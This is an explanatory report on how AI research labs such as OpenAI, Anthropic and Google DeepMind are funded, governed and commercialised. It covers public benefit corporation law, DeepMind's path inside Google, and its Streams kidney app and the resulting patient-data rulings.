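# How AI research labs become commercial companies and move into applied sectors such as health care

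## What an AI research lab is and how it is paid for and governed

An AI research lab is an organisation whose main work is finding out how to build machines that learn, reason and act. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google. All three are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models at or near the current limit of ability. Each began with a research purpose and is now a very large company or part of one. They and smaller labs have also moved into applied sectors, which are fields where AI is used, such as health care, drug development, finance or defence.

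A research lab starts from an open question, whereas a product company starts from something customers will pay for and does whatever research the product needs. The lab may work on its question for years without knowing whether anything saleable will come out, and it usually publishes what it learns, so rivals can use it too. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and promised to share any patents with the world. The distinction between lab and product company has since become less clear, partly because when a frontier lab trains a new model, the same spending pays for both its biggest experiment and its next product.

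### Three changes that go under one name

People who say a lab has "gone commercial" may mean that it has a new owner or legal form, gets its money from a new source, or now researches or sells different things. These changes often happen together, and one can cause another, but each also happens alone.

Veeva Systems, a software developer, listed on the stock market in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a public benefit corporation (a legal form explained below) in 2021. This change did not oblige Veeva to alter its software. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which changed its funding enormously, but it was a public benefit corporation before the sale and still is. OpenAI bought Torch, a health data start-up, around the beginning of 2026, which extended the range of OpenAI's work but did not change its legal form. A change of owner is therefore not in itself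 evidence that a lab's research has changed, and a lab can move far from its founding research without changing its legal form.

### Why research came to need commercial money

The usual explanation for all this is cost, and OpenAI's own figures show how much the cost has changed. In December 2015, a group of donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business committed $1 billion to the new nonprofit. Higginbotham (2015) reported this in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* as technology giants investing $1 billion, but the money was a pledge, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. By 2015 standards, it was a very large endowment for a small group of researchers.

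Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Cash burn is what a company pays out beyond what it takes in. At that rate, about $68 million a day, the entire pledge of 2015 would have lasted just under 15 days. On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the forecast had risen by roughly 80%, to $45 billion, a rate at which the pledge would last about eight days.

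The comparison is not quite fair, because much of OpenAI's spending goes on answering the questions of some 900 million weekly users, which a pure research lab would not have to do. A better figure for research is the $32 billion that OpenAI planned, in the same early 2026 forecast, to spend on training models that year. Some of that is product work too, but it is still 32 times the pledge in a single year. Cash burn also understates total spending, because it counts only the spending that revenue does not cover. With 2026 revenue of about $35 billion, a burn of $45 billion implies total spending of around $80 billion.

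Frontier labs spend most of their money on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Forecasts like this deserve some suspicion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion that autumn and then to $25 billion, before the latest increase. The forecast for 2027 fell from $57 billion to $40 billion.

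Donors and governments would struggle to replace investors and customers as sources of money. Donors would have to repeat the whole 2015 pledge every eight days to cover OpenAI's current cash burn. Governments fund AI on a much smaller scale. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) puts India's national AI programme at $1.25 billion and South Korea's support for its leading AI firms at about $390 million. India's entire programme would cover OpenAI's burn for ten days.

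The cost argument is therefore strong, but people stretch it to cover more than it can. It does not show that a frontier lab must lose money. Anthropic's operating loss in its latest quarter was $567 million against OpenAI's $13.5 billion, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relates from the *Financial Times*. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, by $3.9 billion. (It has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute, so it needs commerce as much as OpenAI does. It has simply leaned more on customers.)

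The argument also doesn't show that a lab needs any particular legal form. From 2019 OpenAI had a capped-profit structure, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple, at first 100 times their money, and gave the rest to the nonprofit. It later said publicly that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. But in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Michael Dorff called a hundredfold return exceptional and said the idea that such a cap would keep investment away "seems rich".

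Those who fund AI labs have their own reasons for doing so. S&P Global describes cloud computing companies that invest billions in labs, which then spend the money on those companies' cloud services, and lenders that accept a lab's chips as security for loans. It also reports that investors are moving capital away from pure research and towards narrower uses, such as health care and law, because general-purpose models are becoming hard to tell apart and therefore hard to charge for. This is evidence of what investors want, but showing that a given lab changed its research to suit them would require evidence from the lab.

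### The legal forms, and who can enforce them

A lab's founders can write any purpose they like into its founding documents. How well that purpose constrains the directors depends on who can challenge them in court or at a shareholders' meeting when they ignore it.

**Nonprofit.** A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to owners, a rule that the law professor Jens Dammann, also speaking to Engadget, calls the non-distribution constraint. American tax law likewise bars a charity from passing any part of its net earnings to a private shareholder or to any individual with a personal interest in the organisation, according to the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* guidance, though the charity can still pay salaries. A nonprofit's assets, as Dorff puts it, must stay dedicated to its purpose, so the directors cannot simply give away something valuable, such as control of a company.

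A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, oversees nonprofits on the public's behalf and can sue one for straying from its purpose. Members of the public generally cannot, even when the named beneficiary is "humanity". Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether one public office has the time and will to pursue a case. A nonprofit's purpose is harder to change than a company's, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell, which is a problem when research costs tens of billions of dollars a year. One solution is for the nonprofit to own or control a company that does sell shares. The ban on distributing profits then applies to the nonprofit but not to the company.

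**Subsidiary of a larger company.** A lab that a larger company has bought outright has one shareholder, which appoints the directors. The leading case on those directors' duties in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle*, from 1988. Anadarko's directors approved certain agreements shortly before its parent, the gas company Panhandle, spun it off. Once independent, Anadarko challenged the agreements in court and lost. The courts held that when the directors approved the agreements, they owed their duty only to Panhandle, not to the people who were about to become Anadarko's shareholders.

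Other countries have different rules. Under Irish law, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Managing Subsidiaries*, directors owe their duty to the subsidiary itself and risk breaching it if they put the parent's interests first. But the parent still chooses the directors, and the result for a research lab is much the same. In both places, company law gives outsiders no way to hold a subsidiary to its founding mission. The mission is protected only by any promises the buyer made at the time of the sale, and only if someone can still insist on them.

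A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company that can pay dividends and sell shares like any other. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, it must also name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware has offered the form since 2013, and both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic use it.

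The duty is weaker than it sounds. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and a balancing decision is proper if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any reasoned decision passes that test, so a board is protected whether it gives up revenue for safety or safety for revenue. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies can therefore excuse their directors from paying damages for such a failure.

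Reporting is light as well. At least once every two years the company must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, the facts under those standards, and an assessment of how it did. The board picks the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or hire anyone outside to check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both. Many other states ask for more, as the law firm Goodwin explains in Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), including outside evaluation and public annual reports. (Goodwin has Delaware's statement coming "biannually", but the word in the statute is "biennially".)

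Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. For a company on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so a group of plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of its shares. Anthropic is listed and worth about $1.4 trillion, so $2 million of shares is enough, roughly one part in 700,000 of the company. A stock market listing therefore lets far more shareholders sue, though people generally expect it to weaken a company's mission. Those shareholders would still have to show that the directors failed the lenient test in section 365, and as investors they may have little interest in the public benefit.

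A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also give up that status by amending its charter. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to adopt a resolution proposing any amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve it. Until 2020, dropping PBC status required approval from two-thirds of the shares. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) lowered that to a majority, and did the same for ordinary companies becoming PBCs. Shareholders cannot amend the charter without the board, but in an ordinary company they elect the board. Founders who want to make PBC status harder to drop can write a higher voting threshold into the charter, which can then be removed only by a vote that meets it.

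The PBC form gives directors room to refuse money. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company, the board of an ordinary Delaware company must in some circumstances sell to the highest bidder. Dammann is "fairly confident" that this does not apply to a PBC, though Dorff told Engadget that nobody had litigated the point. PBC status on its own is best understood as allowing a company to pursue a mission and only weakly obliging it to do so.

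There is also little experience to go on, because the listed PBCs before Anthropic, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all much smaller. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Both big labs have therefore added further mission protection, meaning legal or contractual devices intended to keep a lab to its founding purpose when it could make money by abandoning it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's operating company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

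### Four questions to ask of any lab

A lab's owner, funding and research can each change without the others, so it is more useful to ask four narrower questions than to give a single verdict on whether the lab has "sold out".

- Who pays? The answer may be donors, investors, customers, a parent company or a cloud supplier, and it matters how easily the lab could replace whoever it is.
- Who controls? The people to look for are those who can appoint and dismiss the directors. They need not be the people who own most of the shares.
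- What became of the mission? The founding words may survive in the charter and still have no one to enforce them. The best evidence is an occasion when keeping to the mission would have cost money, and what the lab did then.
- What became of the research? This concerns a lab's research priorities: what it spends researchers and compute on, and what it publishes. It is usually the hardest of the four to answer from outside, since a listed company has to report its revenue every quarter but does not have to report how it divides its computers between open questions and next year's product.

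## DeepMind inside Google: ownership, autonomy and the turn to products

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, aiming to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in January 2014. Few labs that began independently have belonged to a larger company for so long, which makes DeepMind a good case for judging how a rich owner affects a research lab.

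### The sale and its conditions

Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind range from about $500 million to $650 million. Hassabis did not have to sell. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* reports that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis, a former games designer, had sketched out a plan to fund its research by making games. According to *Book review*, an online essay on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Nobody had yet raised enough money as an independent company in 2014, though the reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later did so with difficulty.

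The founders wanted commitments from Google as well as money. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* relayed reports that Google had to create an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but said it was unclear what that meant in practice. According to Time, the lab's leaders also obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

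Hodson later reported a third protection, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed the year before the sale. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. If DeepMind ever built the core technology for AGI, an Ethics Board would control it, and Google could not take it over on its own. This account of the agreement relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

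DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that the three founders and the investor Jaan Tallinn resigned from the company's board on 24 January 2014. Three new directors took office the same day. One of them, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board in July 2025, when it had only two members and Hassabis was not one of them. If control means the power to appoint and dismiss directors, the founders lost it on the day they left the board. They continued to manage the lab and kept whatever power the ethics contract gave them.

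### A lab that billed its owner

DeepMind's British operating company must file annual accounts, which show unusually clearly who funds it. In 2017 its entire income of £54 million came from fees paid by other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and it spent £334 million, according to DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018). In 2018 it lost £470 million and had debts of £1.04 billion falling due, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. In 2019 it lost another £477 million, and a Google company in Ireland waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest, more than DeepMind's losses for 2018 and 2019 combined.

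DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its revenue more than tripled in a year, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported a suggestion that creative accounting explained the jump. Later accounts describe a more ordinary arrangement, in which other Alphabet companies pay DeepMind for research under service agreements, and the fee includes a margin. In 2024, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, the fees came to £1,325 million, about 19% more than the company's administrative costs, and left a profit of £174 million after tax. Because Alphabet is on both sides of these agreements, the profit shows that DeepMind's owner pays more than the work costs, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the research earns money.

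This arrangement suited scientists for a long time. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting them pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. The money paid for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But even then DeepMind was under pressure to look useful. In 2016 it announced that its algorithms had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, and one Google employee dismissed them as PR for a lab that needed to show some value to Alphabet.

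The arrangement also left DeepMind with a single source of money that it could not easily replace. Google LLC, Alphabet's main operating business, has given written assurances of financial support for at least twelve months at a time. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* states that other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce, so the legal entity that Google bought in 2014 now has no staff of its own to take with it if it left.

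### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups among the options. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. According to a passage from The Verge reproduced in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021.

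Google's objection was reasonable from a shareholder's point of view. It had paid more than half a billion dollars for the lab and had just written off £1.1 billion in loans. Since a nonprofit may not distribute profits to an owner, Google would have kept paying for the research while giving up its claim on the proceeds. OpenAI's outside investors had to accept its nonprofit's terms because the nonprofit was already in control when they arrived, whereas DeepMind's founders had already sold their lab and were asking Google to give back control.

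Their main bargaining power came from the staff. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, Hodson reported, and Google preferred employing them indirectly to losing them to Facebook or Apple. This kept DeepMind in London with its own research agenda, but it did not win a new legal structure. When the talks ended, the plan was for an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. It is not publicly known whether this was the board described in the 2014 contract.

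### From research lab to "engine room"

Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, was a second Google AI lab that did its own research in the United States. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made running two separate labs look wasteful, and in 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged them into Google DeepMind. Pichai made Hassabis its chief executive and Dean its chief scientist.

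The merger was nominally a promotion for Hassabis, who now ran nearly all of Google's main AI research. But the merged lab also had to solve Google's most urgent commercial problem, building a model that could compete with OpenAI's. The merger hardly affected the legal structure. In the British company's accounts for 2024, the directors wrote that it had "no impact" on the company's operations.

At first Hassabis had no authority over how Google released its AI products. That changed in 2024, when Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, from the search and advertising division into DeepMind. The Information treated the original arrangement as a flaw in Google's structure that had held it back against OpenAI, and the move as a belated fix. The move made sense if the aim was to ship a chatbot, but it also put a mass-market product inside a research lab. By August 2026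 the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

In June 2025, Pichai created the post of chief AI architect to speed up the use of DeepMind's models in Google's products, and appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu to it. Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai in the new job and remained DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He also moved from London to California.

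DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing over the same years, although they had never been loose. In 2019 researchers were already complaining to Hodson about layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind's reason then was that careless talk about AGI might scare the public. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a tougher review, including a six-month hold on generative AI papers that the lab considered strategic. By then the concern was what rivals might learn from the papers. Held papers can still be published later, but models can lose their lead within six months, so the delay removes much of a paper's value to everyone else.

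DeepMind's stated mission also changed. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) still described the mission as solving intelligence, but in the accounts for 2024 it was to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and "improve billions of people's lives". The newer statement describes a company with users rather than a scientific problem.

### August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of the lab. Google published their messages as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In his message, he called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google". Pichai named no new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, who remains Google's chief AI architect, runs the lab as a senior vice president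 and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

Dean left Google the same day with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google has invested. Alphabet's shares fell about 4%.

Accounts differ on whether this was a demotion. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said he had not been forced out and had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. They also said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. In *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Cai cites earlier Reuters reporting in which some colleagues said Hassabis often put science ahead of making money for Google and had made winning a Nobel Prize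 a business objective (he won one in 2024). Allies inside Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. These accounts are compatible, because a chief executive can willingly leave a job that the company has reshaped into one he does not want.

The more important dispute is over the lab's independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They said that without its own chief executive, the lab was losing some of its independence and becoming part of the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step" that continued a trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership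 would stay in London.

Google's reply is accurate but incomplete. DeepMind is still a distinct unit with its own head, and Pichai already had power over it in 2023, when he merged the labs and put Hassabis in charge. But the engineers make the stronger case about the lab's direction. Hassabis was a founder with his own following who worked 6,000 miles from headquarters, while his successor, Kavukcuoglu, works at headquarters and has a second job putting AI into Google's products. A source of Cai's said senior people in Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, welcomed the appointment. The source expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more product-oriented. Google has not described any procedure that would protect research autonomy if Pichai and the researchers disagreed.

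Google also had less money to spare. Albergotti reports that record capital spending had just pushed its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, below zero for the first time since its 2004 stock market listing. The cash that had protected DeepMind's scientists from commercial pressure was now going into data centres.

### Two explanations for the late models

The reorganisation came while Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue. Its predecessor, Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had outperformed every rival and alarmed OpenAI. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released it when Hassabis stepped back. Albergotti estimated that Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding.

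The lab seems to have concentrated on the products that mattered most to its parent, rather than paid too little attention to products in general. The complaints about Hassabis and the relief at Google Cloud fit the explanation of general neglect, and three of Nolan's engineers blamed the delays on a failure to give priority to coding. But one engineer said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

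The other explanation is exhaustion. The engineer who described the coding mistake had long been working 60-hour weeks, and said that people burn out when every week is an emergency. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, an Axios report, cites company sources who partly blamed low morale for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Within a single week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions to bring Shazeer and his team back from a start-up. Employees attributed such departures to aggressive recruiting, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in a lab before it went public.

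The coding explanation for the original delay fits the order of events better. Google made its choice about coding in 2025, and the two best-known departures came only in the month when the model was due. Fatigue probably slowed the recovery. Both explanations rest on accounts from a handful of anonymous people. Managers who want tighter control can cite the coding explanation, and tired engineers can cite fatigue.

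Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models. Google said it had begun training the model before Kavukcuoglu took over, so the model's strength does not settle whether the reorganisation worked.

### Military work as a test of staff influence

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google adopted AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This was the high point of staff influence at Google, and later attempts to influence the company have been less successful.

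In 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter about Google's cloud contracts with military customers. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate the allegations, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent future military use. Three months later Google had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to Time. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that Google said it was complying with its AI principles. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from those principles.

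The Pentagon agreement followed in April 2026. It allows the US Department of Defense to run Gemini on its classified networks for any government purpose that is lawful. In an open letter, more than 580 of Google's staff, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, urged Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) had earlier put the number of signatories above 600. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the restrictions in the contract "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months arguing against the deal internally, tried to recruit Dean as an ally, and resigned in June.

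OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements similar to Google's. Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. A frontier lab could therefore refuse if it accepted such consequences, but in DeepMind's case the decision belonged to Google.

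In May 2026, a group of DeepMind staff in London sought representation by the Communication Workers Union. Nolan describes this as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. The staff want Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

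A British union can apply for compulsory recognition, but this obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the union could negotiate over military contracts only if Google agreed. Staff can still leave or threaten to. Google takes that threat seriously because its researchers are scarce, and it has paid some people large retention bonuses. But researchers have so far gained no say over who uses their work, and the Pentagon agreement stands.

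### Which promises were binding

The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement appears to have been the only commitment to DeepMind's independence in the form of a signed contract. Lawyers drew it up, and Hodson's source regarded it as solid legal backing for the lab. However, the reported parties were DeepMind and Google, and Google now owns DeepMind outright and chooses its directors. The parties to a contract can normally agree to change or end it, so Google could do either unless the founders were also parties in their own right. The agreement also covered only AGI, so even if fully enforced, it would not have stopped the Brain merger, the change of leadership or a contract for Gemini.

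The promise about military and surveillance use is harder to classify. Time describes it as a condition that the founders won during the sale, so it may have been in the sale documents. Nobody has published its wording, and nobody is known to have tried to enforce it in court. In practice, it has functioned as a statement of intent. The AI principles were company policy, which Google could change without asking anybody. Google's August 2026 promise of research autonomy came from a spokesperson, and greater legal independence was only a proposal.

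The financial terms between DeepMind and Google are much firmer. Service agreements set the fees that Alphabet's companies pay for research, auditors check the accounts each year, and Google LLC promises financial support in writing.

The ethics contract may still matter, because it was supposed to take effect only when AGI arrived. Hassabis wrote in his August message that he feels AGI is "close at hand", but neither he nor Pichai mentioned the Ethics Board.

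## DeepMind in medicine: the Streams app, AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

In 2015 DeepMind began building hospital software, starting with Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors to kidney damage. Streams reached patients within two years, but it got its hospital into trouble over patient records and has since shut down. In 2021 Alphabet set up a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, to make commercial use of DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a medicine in a person.

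### The Royal Free agreement

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors at the Royal Free hospital in London usually read creatinine results in batches at the end of the working day. Researchers at University College London had been working on a faster system. When their project ended in 2015, they and the hospital approached DeepMind.

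On 29 September 2015, the NHS trust that runs the Royal Free and two other hospitals signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited. *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), a High Court judgment on a later claim by patients, sets out the agreement's terms, which described DeepMind as a group within Google UK Limited. In October the trust redirected a live feed of patient data to DeepMind and sent up to four years of older records, covering about 1.6 million people in all. The records could include names, addresses, ethnic origin, test results, past diagnoses and sometimes a doctor's free-text notes.

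Nobody asked the patients for consent or told them that their records were being shared. English law lets hospitals share confidential records without consent in specified circumstances, but the Court of Appeal noted in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) that the trust had not used the procedure for doing so.

Old records were medically useful because a single creatinine reading means little without earlier ones to compare it with, and nobody can predict which past patients will come back. But the agreement went well beyond kidney care, covering diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust also signed a five-year memorandum that made the Royal Free a key site for developing future projects. Google and DeepMind maintain that they dropped the wider plan and used the records only for Streams.

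Streams applied a fixed decision tree that NHS England already required hospitals to build into their laboratory systems, and the app contained no AI. DeepMind added a way to get the result quickly to the right specialist, along with the patient's history.

### The ruling against the hospital

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The main reason, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way and the trust should have been far more open about it. The ICO found that the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles, those that require organisations to process data fairly and lawfully, hold no more than they need, respect people's rights over it and keep it secure.

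The ICO found against the hospital trust because the trust was the "data controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data, while DeepMind was only a "data processor", acting on the trust's instructions. The ICO imposed no fine and let Streams go on using the records, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit.

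DeepMind still accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, the company wrote that it had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, not as something that had to be accountable to patients and the public, and added, "We got that wrong". It also wrote that nobody had raised concerns about data security. That is hard to reconcile with the ICO's finding on the security principle, although there was no report of a leak.

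The number of people whose records DeepMind used in testing is still disputed. The ICO put it at 1.6 million, but a Google employee who had helped to build Streams later estimated in a witness statement that testers had looked at the records of only 200 to 300 patients. Both figures may be right, because all the records were loaded into the system during the tests but staff opened only a small fraction of them. The Court of Appeal did not need to resolve the dispute.

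The trust's auditors, the law firm Linklaters, concluded in May 2018 that the testing had not breached patient confidentiality, since it could count as part of patients' direct care. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health records in England, rejected this. The ICO found the auditors' approach out of line with accepted thinking because it was based on the clinician's conscience instead of the patient's expectations. But in its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO accepted that safety testing had required large volumes of data and said the trust now complied with data protection law.

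### The review panel and the move to Google

DeepMind had invited nine outsiders, including the former MP Julian Huppert and the editor of *The Lancet*, Richard Horton, to scrutinise its health work. The reviewers were unpaid, had a budget to hire their own experts and published annual reports. In the first report, in July 2017, they agreed with critics that the original deal had been unclear, as reported in ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. In the second, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its links to Alphabet. Such open scrutiny was unusual for a technology company, but the panel could only advise and existed at DeepMind's discretion.

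In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had worked with Hodson on a study of the Royal Free deal, objected that this broke DeepMind's 2016 promise that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that the records remained under the strict control of the hospitals, which would still make any decisions about using them.

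The reply was accurate about legal control, but Powles's objection was about separation from Google, and Streams was about to become a Google product. DeepMind could keep its promise of separation only as long as its owner chose to respect it. DeepMind also closed the review panel, saying that a body designed for a British operation did not suit a global one. The reviewers therefore lost their role just as their question about Alphabet became urgent.

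The hospitals had more power than the reviewers because Google needed each hospital to agree to a new contract. Most agreed in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital, which had never used Streams, declined.

### The patients' claim in court

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. Under English procedure, one person can represent a group whose members have not signed up, but only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides therefore agreed that every member, even the one with the weakest case, needed a realistic claim.

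The judges imagined someone who had visited a hospital once about nothing sensitive and then posted everything about the visit on social media. Such a person could not reasonably expect the same facts to stay private, so the claim failed for everybody. Williams struck it out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Oddly, this rule means that the more people a company takes data from, the more likely the group is to include someone with no case.

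The courts did not find that Google had acted lawfully. Both sides accepted, as Sharp and colleagues recorded, that individual patients might sue and win if they were not out of time. The judges also wrote that Google had taken and used large quantities of medical data for its own commercial purposes without the patients' knowledge or consent. Google's barrister had cited newspaper interviews with Prismall about organ donation and with another patient about Streams to show that patients sometimes publicise their own treatment. The judges called Google's reliance on these interviews "not an attractive one".

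### Whether Streams helped patients

Connell and colleagues compared emergency patients who had kidney injury at the Royal Free before the launch (May 2016 to January 2017) and after it (May to September 2017). They used Barnet, a hospital in the same trust without the app, as a comparison. Their main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its usual level by the time the patient went home.

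They found no sign of an immediate improvement on this measure. The odds of recovery after the launch were an estimated 1.03 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval (0.56 to 1.87) that included both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. Recovery rates at the Royal Free began to rise over the following weeks, but the change in trend did not differ significantly from Barnet's. The most encouraging result was for deaths within 30 days, with an odds ratio of 0.44, but the confidence interval (0.19 to 1.01) just included no effect, and the difference from Barnet was again not significant.

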